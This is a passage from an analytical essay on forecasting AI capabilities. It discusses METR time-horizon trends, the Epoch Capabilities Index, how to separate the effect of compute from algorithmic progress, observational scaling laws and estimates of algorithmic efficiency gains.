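The doubling time is steadier. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis because, as with compute, an error of the same proportion in every model's estimate does not change the slope. The doubling time changed more when METR (2026) went from 170 tasks to 228, falling from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from 4.6× to 6.9×. Part of that difference may come from a different set of models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 it had measured before.

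Errors that grow with task length change the estimated trend. Suppose measured horizons double every 131 days for two years, but the newest model's true horizon is 40% below its measured one. A two-point estimate using the true value gives a doubling time of 151 days. Kwa credits METR's Tom Cunningham with observing that a systematic error in the long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

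The time a task takes humans may not be an even scale of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains on METR's chart. Trends that include the years when models crossed the flat stretch will show faster growth than the models' ability alone would produce.

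### Four curves through the same points

METR fits an exponential, which means a constant doubling time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tried four shapes on the 2026 version of the data: a constant doubling time, two curves that allow the doubling time to shrink, and an S-curve that levels off. The model behind them lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, which METR's formula ignores. All four fit the existing results about equally well. They give these average dates for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, the second being a threshold that some forecasters connect with fully automated coding:

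| Growth curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

A few more models won't quickly settle which curve is right, because the curves separate mainly beyond the range of the data. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would favour a constant doubling time or slight acceleration. The reanalysis then added the older models and again found that the four curves fit about equally well, although the data have a visible kink that is hard to fit with any single smooth curve. Kwa similarly says there is little data on one parameter in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. That parameter sets how fast the growth in horizons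 accelerates, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The same exchange showed that 80% horizons are far less settled than 50% ones. For the leading model of late 2025, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. The reanalysis estimated about 5 minutes because it averaged over hard tasks as well as typical ones. The METR researcher answered that METR's simpler curve already comes close to that average. The statistician who works with METR had built another model that also averages this way, and its estimates were about twice as long as METR's. Much of the difference seems to come from whether noise in the expert estimates of task length is treated as part of the tasks or as measurement error.

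### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR gives every model the same kind of test. Epoch AI works with whatever results exist, from 41 benchmarks as of late 2026. It runs some of these tests itself, takes others from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' own reports for a third group. To combine them, Epoch AI borrows a method that educational researchers use to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score s of a model on a benchmark is

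s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, meaning how sharply it separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can still behave differently. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

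Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since a score near either end gives little information about the model's capability.

When a model has been tested on more than one benchmark, its scores can be used to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on X. Model B scores 73% on X and 50% on Y. The formula puts B ten points above A, and Y ten points above X in difficulty, so A should score about 27% on Y, even though it was never tested on Y. The calculation assumes that a single general ability determines scores on both benchmarks. If B did well on X only because its developer had trained it on similar questions, Y would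 look harder than it is, and every other model tested mainly on Y would gain points.

The index also treats missing scores as uninformative. Epoch AI gives priority to frontier models in its own testing, so smaller models have more missing scores. This is mostly harmless, because the choice of which models to test depends on how strong they already appear to be. Selective reporting by developers distorts the index more. If a model would average 50% on ten benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, with random variation of ten percentage points, and its developer reports only the four best results, the reported average would be about 59%. The model would gain nearly four points on the index, or three months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The developer-reported benchmarks on Epoch AI's list are mostly older ones, such as MMLU and GSM8K, so inflated reports would raise the early part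 of the trend and make growth look slower.

Another assumption is that equal gaps in score represent equal gains in capability. The forum essay *General capability* compares ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not represent the same gain as the step from 85 to 100. A linear trend in ECI means that the log-odds of success on benchmarks of a given difficulty rise steadily, but usefulness or research ability may not rise steadily.

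Forecasters sometimes convert the index into a time horizon. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, this gives a doubling every 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's figure of 131 days. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because METR's time horizons are one of the index's 41 benchmarks and the rule was derived from the models METR had measured. Anthropic keeps a similar index, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used it to estimate how fast the company's models were improving.

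### Budgets and set-ups

Costa argues that a score depends on the model, the prompting, and the amount of compute allowed. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks, so newer models may get a different setup from older ones. When METR changed its evaluation software in January 2026, it found that the switch explained only a small part of the change in its time horizon estimates.

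Token limits probably matter more, because long tasks consume more tokens. A fixed limit turns unfinished attempts into failures, mostly on the tasks that determine the strongest models' time horizons. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens.

GPT-5's results give an idea of how much a bigger compute budget could add. If the model passes a third of tasks every time, a third never and a third half the time, one attempt succeeds on 50% of tasks. Four attempts, with a reliable way to pick the best, succeed on 65%. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, moving from 50% to 65% at a given task length multiplies the 50% horizon by about 2.7. At METR's doubling time, that equals six months of progress, achieved with four times the computing and the same model. The gain would be smaller wherever nobody can tell which attempt was right.

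When companies use AI themselves, their budgets are very different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, puts the median researcher's daily use in October at $2,400 at list prices, and 90th-percentile use at $23,000.

### Benchmarks and work inside companies

OpenAI's update also reports how often agents completed the tasks its researchers gave them, without human help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

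METR's formula can convert these rates into a rough horizon. Using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges, the March figures give a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and a β of 1.0, and the October figures give 2.2 hours and a β of 0.66. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, which is a doubling time of five months, compared with about four months on METR's chart. The 80% horizon from the same curves hardly grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These calculations don't test the fit, because a two-parameter curve always passes exactly through two points, and the 80% figures extrapolate far below two hours.

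Naam reaches a similar conclusion using more of the companies' data. At 80% success, he puts the horizon for real research tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates made by converting ECI scores into METR horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam argues that the benchmark charts badly overstate current ability and that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted.

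A constant gap between benchmark and real-work horizons would matter less for forecasts than a widening one. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 4.3 months each, models would reach any given horizon on real work about 22 months after they reach it on the benchmark. If the gap widens, the delay is not fixed, and extending the benchmark trend also overstates the growth rate on real work. OpenAI's figures support a widening gap much more clearly at 80% success than at 50%.

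Part of the gap comes from how human time is defined. METR's human times come from professionals new to the task, and a specialist who knows the code can be much faster. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The benchmark horizons in the comparison are also extrapolated. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's, but the longest on the METR chart Naam shows is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

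The mix of tasks also differs, and it changes over time. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models. Between August and October, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In September, OpenAI observed that researchers were delegating more higher-level and longer work over time. If a fifth of all tasks moved from monitoring runs to writing serving code, the overall success rate would fall by 11 percentage points with no change in the agents. Internal figures may therefore understate improvement because of the tasks researchers choose, much as benchmarks overstate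 ability because of the tasks evaluators choose.

OpenAI's measurement also has weaknesses. In September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. If November's figures also leave out such cases, and a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks were uncertain, the true October success rate for those tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. According to the September post, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so a success rate that counts assisted work would be much higher than one that doesn't.

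In a January note, Kwa anticipated some of this dispute, warning that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can hand over tasks of that length, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. Doubling the horizon need not double the amount of automation either, since the remaining failures may be more complex and take longer to repair. Kwa still stood by the long-run slope, a doubling every six to seven months since 2019, and by the resulting projection that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Naam's argument doesn't affect the slope on benchmark tasks, but it does undermine the inference from a month on METR's chart to a month of someone's job, an inference Kwa did not endorse.

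### The November 2026 results

The projection for 2030 already looks too slow on METR's own measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, with task length doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, so even at seven months each, a model would reach 167 hours around the end of 2027. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, which is about the length now reported.

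METR needed a new test because the 228-task version was nearly saturated by February, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report. From May, METR also warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the 20 November update, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

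METR can therefore still tell the strongest models apart from weaker ones, but its estimates of their time horizons in hours are uncertain. The horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in about seven months, a doubling every four months. If the estimates for the long tasks are double the true values, the later horizon is 20 hours and the doubling time is more than nine months. The two horizons also come from different versions of the test, and Costa found that METR's previous revision had widened the differences between models.

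Programs can't grade the open-ended tasks, so METR used human graders. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Grades like these rank models but don't measure the distance between them, and with so few tasks a forecaster has no trend to extend.

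## Separating the effect of compute from the passage of time

Between 2019 and 2025, METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, while training compute for the largest language models grew about 5× per year. If compute growth slows, as the supply of chips suggests it will, a forecaster needs to know how much of the growth in time horizons came from the extra compute. A natural starting point is an equation that includes both influences:

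log₂ h(t) = a + b × log₂ C(t) + c × t

Here h is the time horizon, C is training compute and t is the date in years. The coefficient b is the number of horizon doublings that come with each doubling of compute, and c is the number that would occur each year at fixed compute, through better algorithms, better data and anything else that improved over time.

The difficulty is that compute followed a log-linear trend of its own. Substituting log₂ C(t) = d + g × t gives

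log₂ h(t) = (a + b × d) + (b × g + c) × t

A fit to such data finds the sum b × g + c but not its parts. A doubling every seven months is 1.71 doublings per year, and 5× growth in compute is 2.32 doublings per year, so every pair of values with 2.32 × b + c = 1.71 fits equally well. Three of these pairs give very different forecasts of what happens if compute growth halves on the log scale, from 5× to 2.2× per year, or stops:

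| Source of past growth | b | c | Doubling time at 5× | Doubling time at 2.2× | Doubling time with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 0.74 | 0 | 7 months | 14 months | No growth |
| Half compute, half time | 0.37 | 0.86 | 7 months | 9.3 months | 14 months |
| Time only | 0 | 1.71 | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |

### What departures from the trend can reveal

Real compute figures do not lie exactly on a line. Some models use more or less compute than others of the same date, and these departures are the only information that the data contain about b. Statisticians call the problem collinearity, and they measure it with the variance inflation factor:

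VIF = 1 ÷ (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between log compute and release date. At r = 0.95 the variance of the estimate of b is 10 times what it would be if compute and date were unrelated, and at r = 0.99 it is 50 times. The standard errors are therefore 3.2 and 7.1 times as large. If uncorrelated data would have given b to within ±0.1, a correlation of 0.99 gives it to within ±0.7, which covers nearly the whole range in the table. An analyst could make up for this with 50 times as many models, but Costa found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

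Errors in the compute figures make this worse. Earlier, the formula λ = V ÷ (V + E) gave the share of the true slope that survives random errors, where V is the variance of log compute and E that of the errors. Once the equation includes the date, only the part of V that the date does not explain still counts:

λ = V × (1 − r²) ÷ (V × (1 − r²) + E)

Suppose compute caused all the growth across models that span four orders of magnitude of compute, with r = 0.95. If the compute figures are accurate to within a factor of 3, λ is 0.62. The analyst would then find b = 0.46 and c = 0.66, and would wrongly credit 38% of the growth to the passage of time. With errors within a factor of 10, that share would be 74%. This happens because dates are known exactly, so the analysis attributes to time the growth that the inexact compute figures fail to explain.

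Other errors push b upwards. A developer with a better algorithm gets a better model, earns more from it and can afford more compute for the next one. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes this loop and puts revenue growth at the frontier companies it tracks at 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and an annualised 8× in 2026. If better algorithms lead to more compute in this way, a regression will attribute some of the algorithms' effect to compute.

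### Comparing models of the same period or family

One way around collinearity is to compare large and small models released at about the same time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* takes this approach with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its regression has a separate intercept for each of three periods and for each developer, so the effect of compute no longer has to be separated from a linear time trend. Training compute at the 95th percentile is 1,321 times that at the 5th, and much of this variation is unrelated to release date because developers release models of several sizes together. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 0.79. The paper attributes 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute.

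The coefficient of 0.79 is more believable than the 80–90% share of the gain attributed to compute. The paper compares Llama 2 70B, the best model in its earliest period, with GPT-4.5, the best in its latest, and estimates that the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000×. Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so that growth would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷, but the high end of the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is 7 × 10²⁶. GPT-4 is also a better starting point than Llama 2 because it came out four months earlier and used about 25 times the compute. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew between 3× and 33×. If the coefficient stays at 0.79, compute then accounts for between a third and two-thirds of the combined gain from compute and shared algorithmic progress, compared with four-fifths if compute grew 5,000×.

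*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes a narrower comparison, using three families of Meta's models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), each with four sizes. Within a family the training recipe is the same, so differences in score should come from compute alone. The paper averages the three families' slopes of score against compute and applies the result to frontier models. It concludes that about 0.3 of the 0.55 units the frontier gains each year would come even if compute were held fixed.

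The slopes come from only three model families, and they differ. Llama 3.1 has a slope of 0.12, against 0.18 and 0.20 for the older families, and a lower slope means that more of the trend is due to the passage of time. The paper treats the Llama 3.1 result with suspicion but finds no good reason to drop it. It puts the gain at fixed compute at 0.1 to 0.5 units per year, or between a fifth and nine-tenths of the whole trend. If compute growth halved and the fixed-compute gain stayed the same, the frontier would gain between 0.33 and 0.53 units per year.

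The condition about the fixed-compute gain matters because better algorithms come from research, which also uses compute. If growth in compute slows, c may fall too, and we cannot estimate by how much from comparisons within a model family.

### A forecast of what slower compute would do

The most explicit attempt to forecast the effect of a slowdown comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that the time horizon h depends on the product of training compute C and an algorithmic multiplier A, so that a model with A = 2 performs as if its developer had used twice the compute. Algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

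dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is experimental compute, λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. For that ratio to stay constant, A has to grow λ/β times as fast as E on the log scale. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms settle to this rate within months while compute is growing quickly. The growth rate of the horizon is then

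g_h = γ × (g_C + (λ/β) × g_E)

where g_C and g_E are the growth rates of training and experimental compute, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, this becomes γ × (1 + λ/β) × g. Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving one halves the other.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at 0.454 and algorithmic progress at about 3.5× per year, which together give 0.83 horizon doublings per year from algorithms, or 48% of the seven-month trend. That share is almost the same as in the "half compute, half time" row of the table, but the model predicts that the horizon would double every 14 months if compute growth halved, as in the "compute only" row. Its prediction differs from the "half compute, half time" row only because it assumes that research compute drives algorithmic progress.

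| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025 | Observed in METR's data |
| OpenAI's research compute grew at a constant rate from 2018 to 2025 | Estimated from tax filings and Epoch AI's spending data, with guesses about chips, prices and utilisation |
| Horizon rises as a power of compute when algorithms are fixed | Tested on two model families |
| Experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress | Assumed |
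| Training and experimental compute grow at the same rate | Assumed |
| OpenAI's compute spending to 2030 | OpenAI's own projections, as reported by The Information |
| Compute growth after 2030 | Assumed to stay at the 2029–2030 rate |

The test uses Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. The Llama horizons come from METR's task suite, though they were measured less carefully than in METR's usual evaluations. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores. They then fitted log horizon against log training compute, with a separate level for each combination of family and benchmark but one slope for all 30 data points. Compute explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for the separate levels (partial R²).

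The points level off at the top. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same loss in an ideally balanced run, which raised the R² to 0.949. A curve with diminishing returns fits better, with an R² of 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two model families.

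The test checks whether more compute lengthens the horizon at a steady rate when algorithms are fixed. Even a perfect fit would not test the most important assumption, which is about what makes algorithms improve, because the data on model families contain no information about that.

Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizons by combining their ratio of horizon growth to compute growth with OpenAI's projected spending. They assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. OpenAI's compute then follows its old trend until about 2028, after which its growth slows. A horizon of one month at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success the delay is seven years. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the growth towards them comes after the slowdown. If compute has diminishing returns, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50%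 success rises from two years to seven.

If a slowdown starting around 2028 delays a milestone due in 2029 by four years, growth after the slowdown must run at about a third of its old rate or less. Compute growth would fall from 3.3× per year to about 1.5×, close to the 1.49× that cheaper chips alone have been providing. The projection therefore roughly describes a company whose compute spending stops growing. This is one possible future, based on what a company expected in 2025 and told its investors, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative.

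### How the slowdown model has fared

The forecast's starting point is already out of date. From GPT-6 Astra's reported 40-hour horizon, models would reach a one-month horizon around the end of 2027 even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. That is before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would delay only later milestones.

Recent data also cast doubt on the proportionality between compute and horizons. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a horizon doubling time of four months after 2024, compared with seven months since 2019, which moves the projected date for a one-month horizon from the end of 2029 to the end of 2027. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had grown about 6× over the previous nine months, or doubled every three and a half months. OpenAI's research compute grew about as fast as its horizons up to 2025, so if horizon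 growth is proportional to compute growth, the growth rate of that compute should have risen from 3.3× per year to about 11×. But OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025 was only 1.8 times its 2024 spending, enough for perhaps 2.7 times as much compute after allowing for cheaper chips.

The most likely reason is that reasoning models arrived and improved capabilities faster than the growth in compute would suggest. Epoch AI found that a separate trend for reasoning models, with a one-off jump and growth two to three times faster, best fits three of its four capability measures. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, shows no acceleration. Epoch AI also notes that within a few months, developers began spending more compute on answers, using more reinforcement learning and having models produce reasoning tokens. The effects of these changes are as hard to separate as those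 of compute and time.

Anthropic's recent progress also tests the assumption that experiments rather than labour limit research. METR's November 2026 assessment, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes, found that the company's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this and attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

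The slowdown model could still explain the acceleration, but only if growth in experimental compute had sped up enormously. Whitfill and colleagues use a value of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that value, if Anthropic's training and experimental compute had both been growing 4× per year, and training compute had stayed at that rate, experimental compute would have had to grow about 50× per year. AI labour is a much simpler explanation than such a jump.

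Whitfill and colleagues state that their model holds only as long as compute is the bottleneck, and that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up AI research without needing more chips. When they add human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× per year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human labour barely changes the result. AI labour could change it much more because it can grow much faster. However, AI labour also needs compute, so a shortage of chips might slow its growth, and nobody has yet estimated by how much.

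### Predicting scores from other scores

Another line of work, observational scaling laws, forecasts capability without using compute, despite its name. To fit a conventional scaling law, a developer trains the same design at several sizes and measures how performance changes with compute. Few researchers can afford this. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 public models from 21 families.

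They first collected each model's results on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, the mathematics test GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations cover about 97% of the variation. The largest, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, covers nearly 80% on its own. Ruan and colleagues treat these combinations as a model's underlying capabilities, S, and use them to predict its success rate p on some harder task:

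log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β · S

Compute enters through a second equation, which has its own coefficients for each model family f:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

Within a family, capability rises almost linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. The lines differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. The term ν_f contains everything that makes one family more efficient than another, including the algorithmic progress made between their release dates.

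Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and using it to predict the performance of stronger ones. For most tests they used the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the other 30. The predictions were accurate even for tasks, such as unscrambling words, on which ability had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size. Predictions from training compute were much worse, probably because compute is not comparable between model families. They also used results from weaker models to accurately predict how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would perform on a benchmark for AI agents.

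The test on future models is the most convincing one because, unlike in a backtest, nobody could have adjusted the method to fit the results. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up. However, the test covers only four months, and it checks whether scores are still correlated in newer models, not how fast models improve.

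The method can't predict what a model with ten times the compute would score on a new task, because the forecaster would first need that model's scores on the simple benchmarks, so someone must already have trained it. θ_f and ν_f are unknown for a family that does not exist yet. The method also doesn't include dates, so it can't predict arrival times.

The paper's charts are easy to misread because their horizontal axis shows benchmark scores expressed in FLOP. Ruan and colleagues convert each model's scores into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match them, so a model from an efficient family sits further to the right than its actual training compute would put it. In July 2024, they added a clarification that their predictions use benchmark results, not training compute.

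### Forecasting agents by release date

A dated forecast requires adding a trend in capabilities over time. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to do this. Each starts from either a model's release date or its pretraining compute, then predicts the benchmark score directly or through one of two intermediate measures of general ability. These measures are PC-1, the main combination of scores that Ruan and colleagues identified, and the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

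For the backtest, they took 38 models with results on six benchmarks, sorted them by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. The error is the typical distance between predicted and actual scores for frontier models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Starting point | Directly to score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
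|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Log compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

The best method starts from the date and is typically off by about eight percentage points. Compute works slightly better than the date when the method forecasts a score directly. These errors are based on few models, and some test windows were only two months long, so small differences in the table could be chance. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about how the methods perform over longer periods.

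Pimpale and colleagues also compared the same predictors across all 38 models, not just the frontier, in a simpler test that fits only the final step to a score. Compute did clearly better than the date, with an error of 0.102 against 0.146. Collinearity explains the contrast with the frontier result. At the frontier, a later date usually means both more compute and better algorithms, which is also the reason they suggest for the date's success. Across all models, a small one can come out on the same day as a large one, so the date is a poor guide to ability.

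They predicted Elo from date, and then benchmark scores from Elo, because most frontier developers no longer publish compute. In early 2025 they predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 and reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, the machine learning research tasks that METR uses, they expected agents to match human experts around December 2026. The interval for that forecast runs from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be of much use.

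How people use a model can matter more than the choice of forecasting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold, but 62% with the best public one. They therefore published a separate forecast for simple scaffolds, which predicts that models will reach 90% in January 2028, almost two years later than in their other forecast. They warned that both forecasts might be too cautious, since almost all the data predates reasoning models.

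### When the conditions change

A backtest can show that a trend continued but not why, because forecasts that disagree about the cause can agree about every past result. The three rows in the table at the start of this part would get identical scores in any backtest covering years when compute grew steadily. A good backtest is therefore a reason to trust the trend while compute, algorithms and spending keep growing together, but not a reason to prefer one explanation over another.

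Changes in the trend are also hard to recognise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a method for detecting sudden accelerations. On real data, it finds that frontier growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units per year around April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out. But on simulated data with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average.

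A slowdown in compute growth would eventually separate the explanations, but slowly. If compute growth halved tomorrow, horizons would double every 14 months under "compute only" and every 9.3 months under "half compute, half time", so the two predictions would differ by a factor of 1.35 after a year. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, and the predictions would take 28 months to differ by that much. Results from many models would narrow the uncertainty sooner, provided that no new training method arrived in the meantime. That condition may not hold, since in the last few years compute for the best models grew more slowly than the trend just as reasoning models appeared.

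A government considering a limit on training compute would have to decide before such evidence exists, and would have to specify which compute to limit. In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, a freeze on the size of final training runs sets g_C to zero but leaves experimental compute growing. With λ/β at 0.95, horizon growth would fall by about half, to a doubling every 14 months. In the same model, a freeze on all research compute would eventually stop horizon growth, though the effect would be smaller if AI labour can replace experiments. A trend line fitted to past horizons gives the same forecast for all of these policies, because it contains no term for anything that a policy could change.

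## Estimating algorithmic progress from published models

Researchers can express improvement at fixed compute as algorithmic progress, the factor by which the compute needed to match an older model falls each year. Forecasters multiply this rate by the growth in physical compute to get growth in "effective compute", so an error in the rate compounds with every year of the forecast. Published estimates for language models range from about 1.6× to 20× per year.

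### A regression on the calendar

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the estimate that most later studies start from. They searched about 200 papers for language models tested on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one mainly from newspapers. For about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they found the publication date, the number of parameters N, the size of the training dataset D and the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They began with a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

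L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the losses due to having too few parameters and too little data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both kinds of efficiency grow exponentially with the calendar year Y. They dropped E, which their data could not pin down, and fitted

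L = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

where Y₀ is a reference year. The rate of progress is a ratio. If loss falls by β_year per year with data held fixed, and by β for each unit of log data, then a year of progress is worth β_year ÷ β units of log data. Their estimates give

data efficiency: 0.036 ÷ 0.040 = 0.90 per year

parameter efficiency: 0.004 ÷ 0.068 = 0.06 per year

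Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to 0.96 on the natural-log scale, or 2.6× per year. From resampled data, Ho and colleagues estimated a median doubling time of 8.4 months for effective compute (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or growth of 2.7× per year (1.8× to 6.3×).

Neither year coefficient differs significantly from zero on its own, but the combined rate does. The ratio is also sensitive to its denominator, β, because β is so small. If β were 0.050 instead of 0.040, the estimated growth in data efficiency would be 0.72 per year instead of 0.90.

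Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their model by leaving out one data point at a time and predicting it. The ten best versions together give a median doubling time of 7.8 months for efficiency, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact formula. But all the versions assume that efficiency depends on the date, so the comparison can't test that assumption.

Applying the rate to the whole period from 2014 to 2023 gives about 14 doublings, or a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues note this and call the extrapolation naive. They add that some innovations may help much more at one scale than at another.

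### Whitfill's objection

The fitted equation assigns every developer the same algorithmic efficiency on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than academic groups. Such differences would only add noise if they were unrelated to scale, but developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, for example in small experiments. The differences in quality that the equation omits are therefore correlated with scale, and the estimated effect of scale includes some of their effect.

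Ordinary regression algebra gives the size of the error. Whitfill simplifies by assuming a model with so many parameters that only the data term matters, and no irreducible loss. Let ε be the hidden part of a developer's data efficiency, with an average of zero and no correlation with the date. Measuring Y from the reference year and taking logarithms gives

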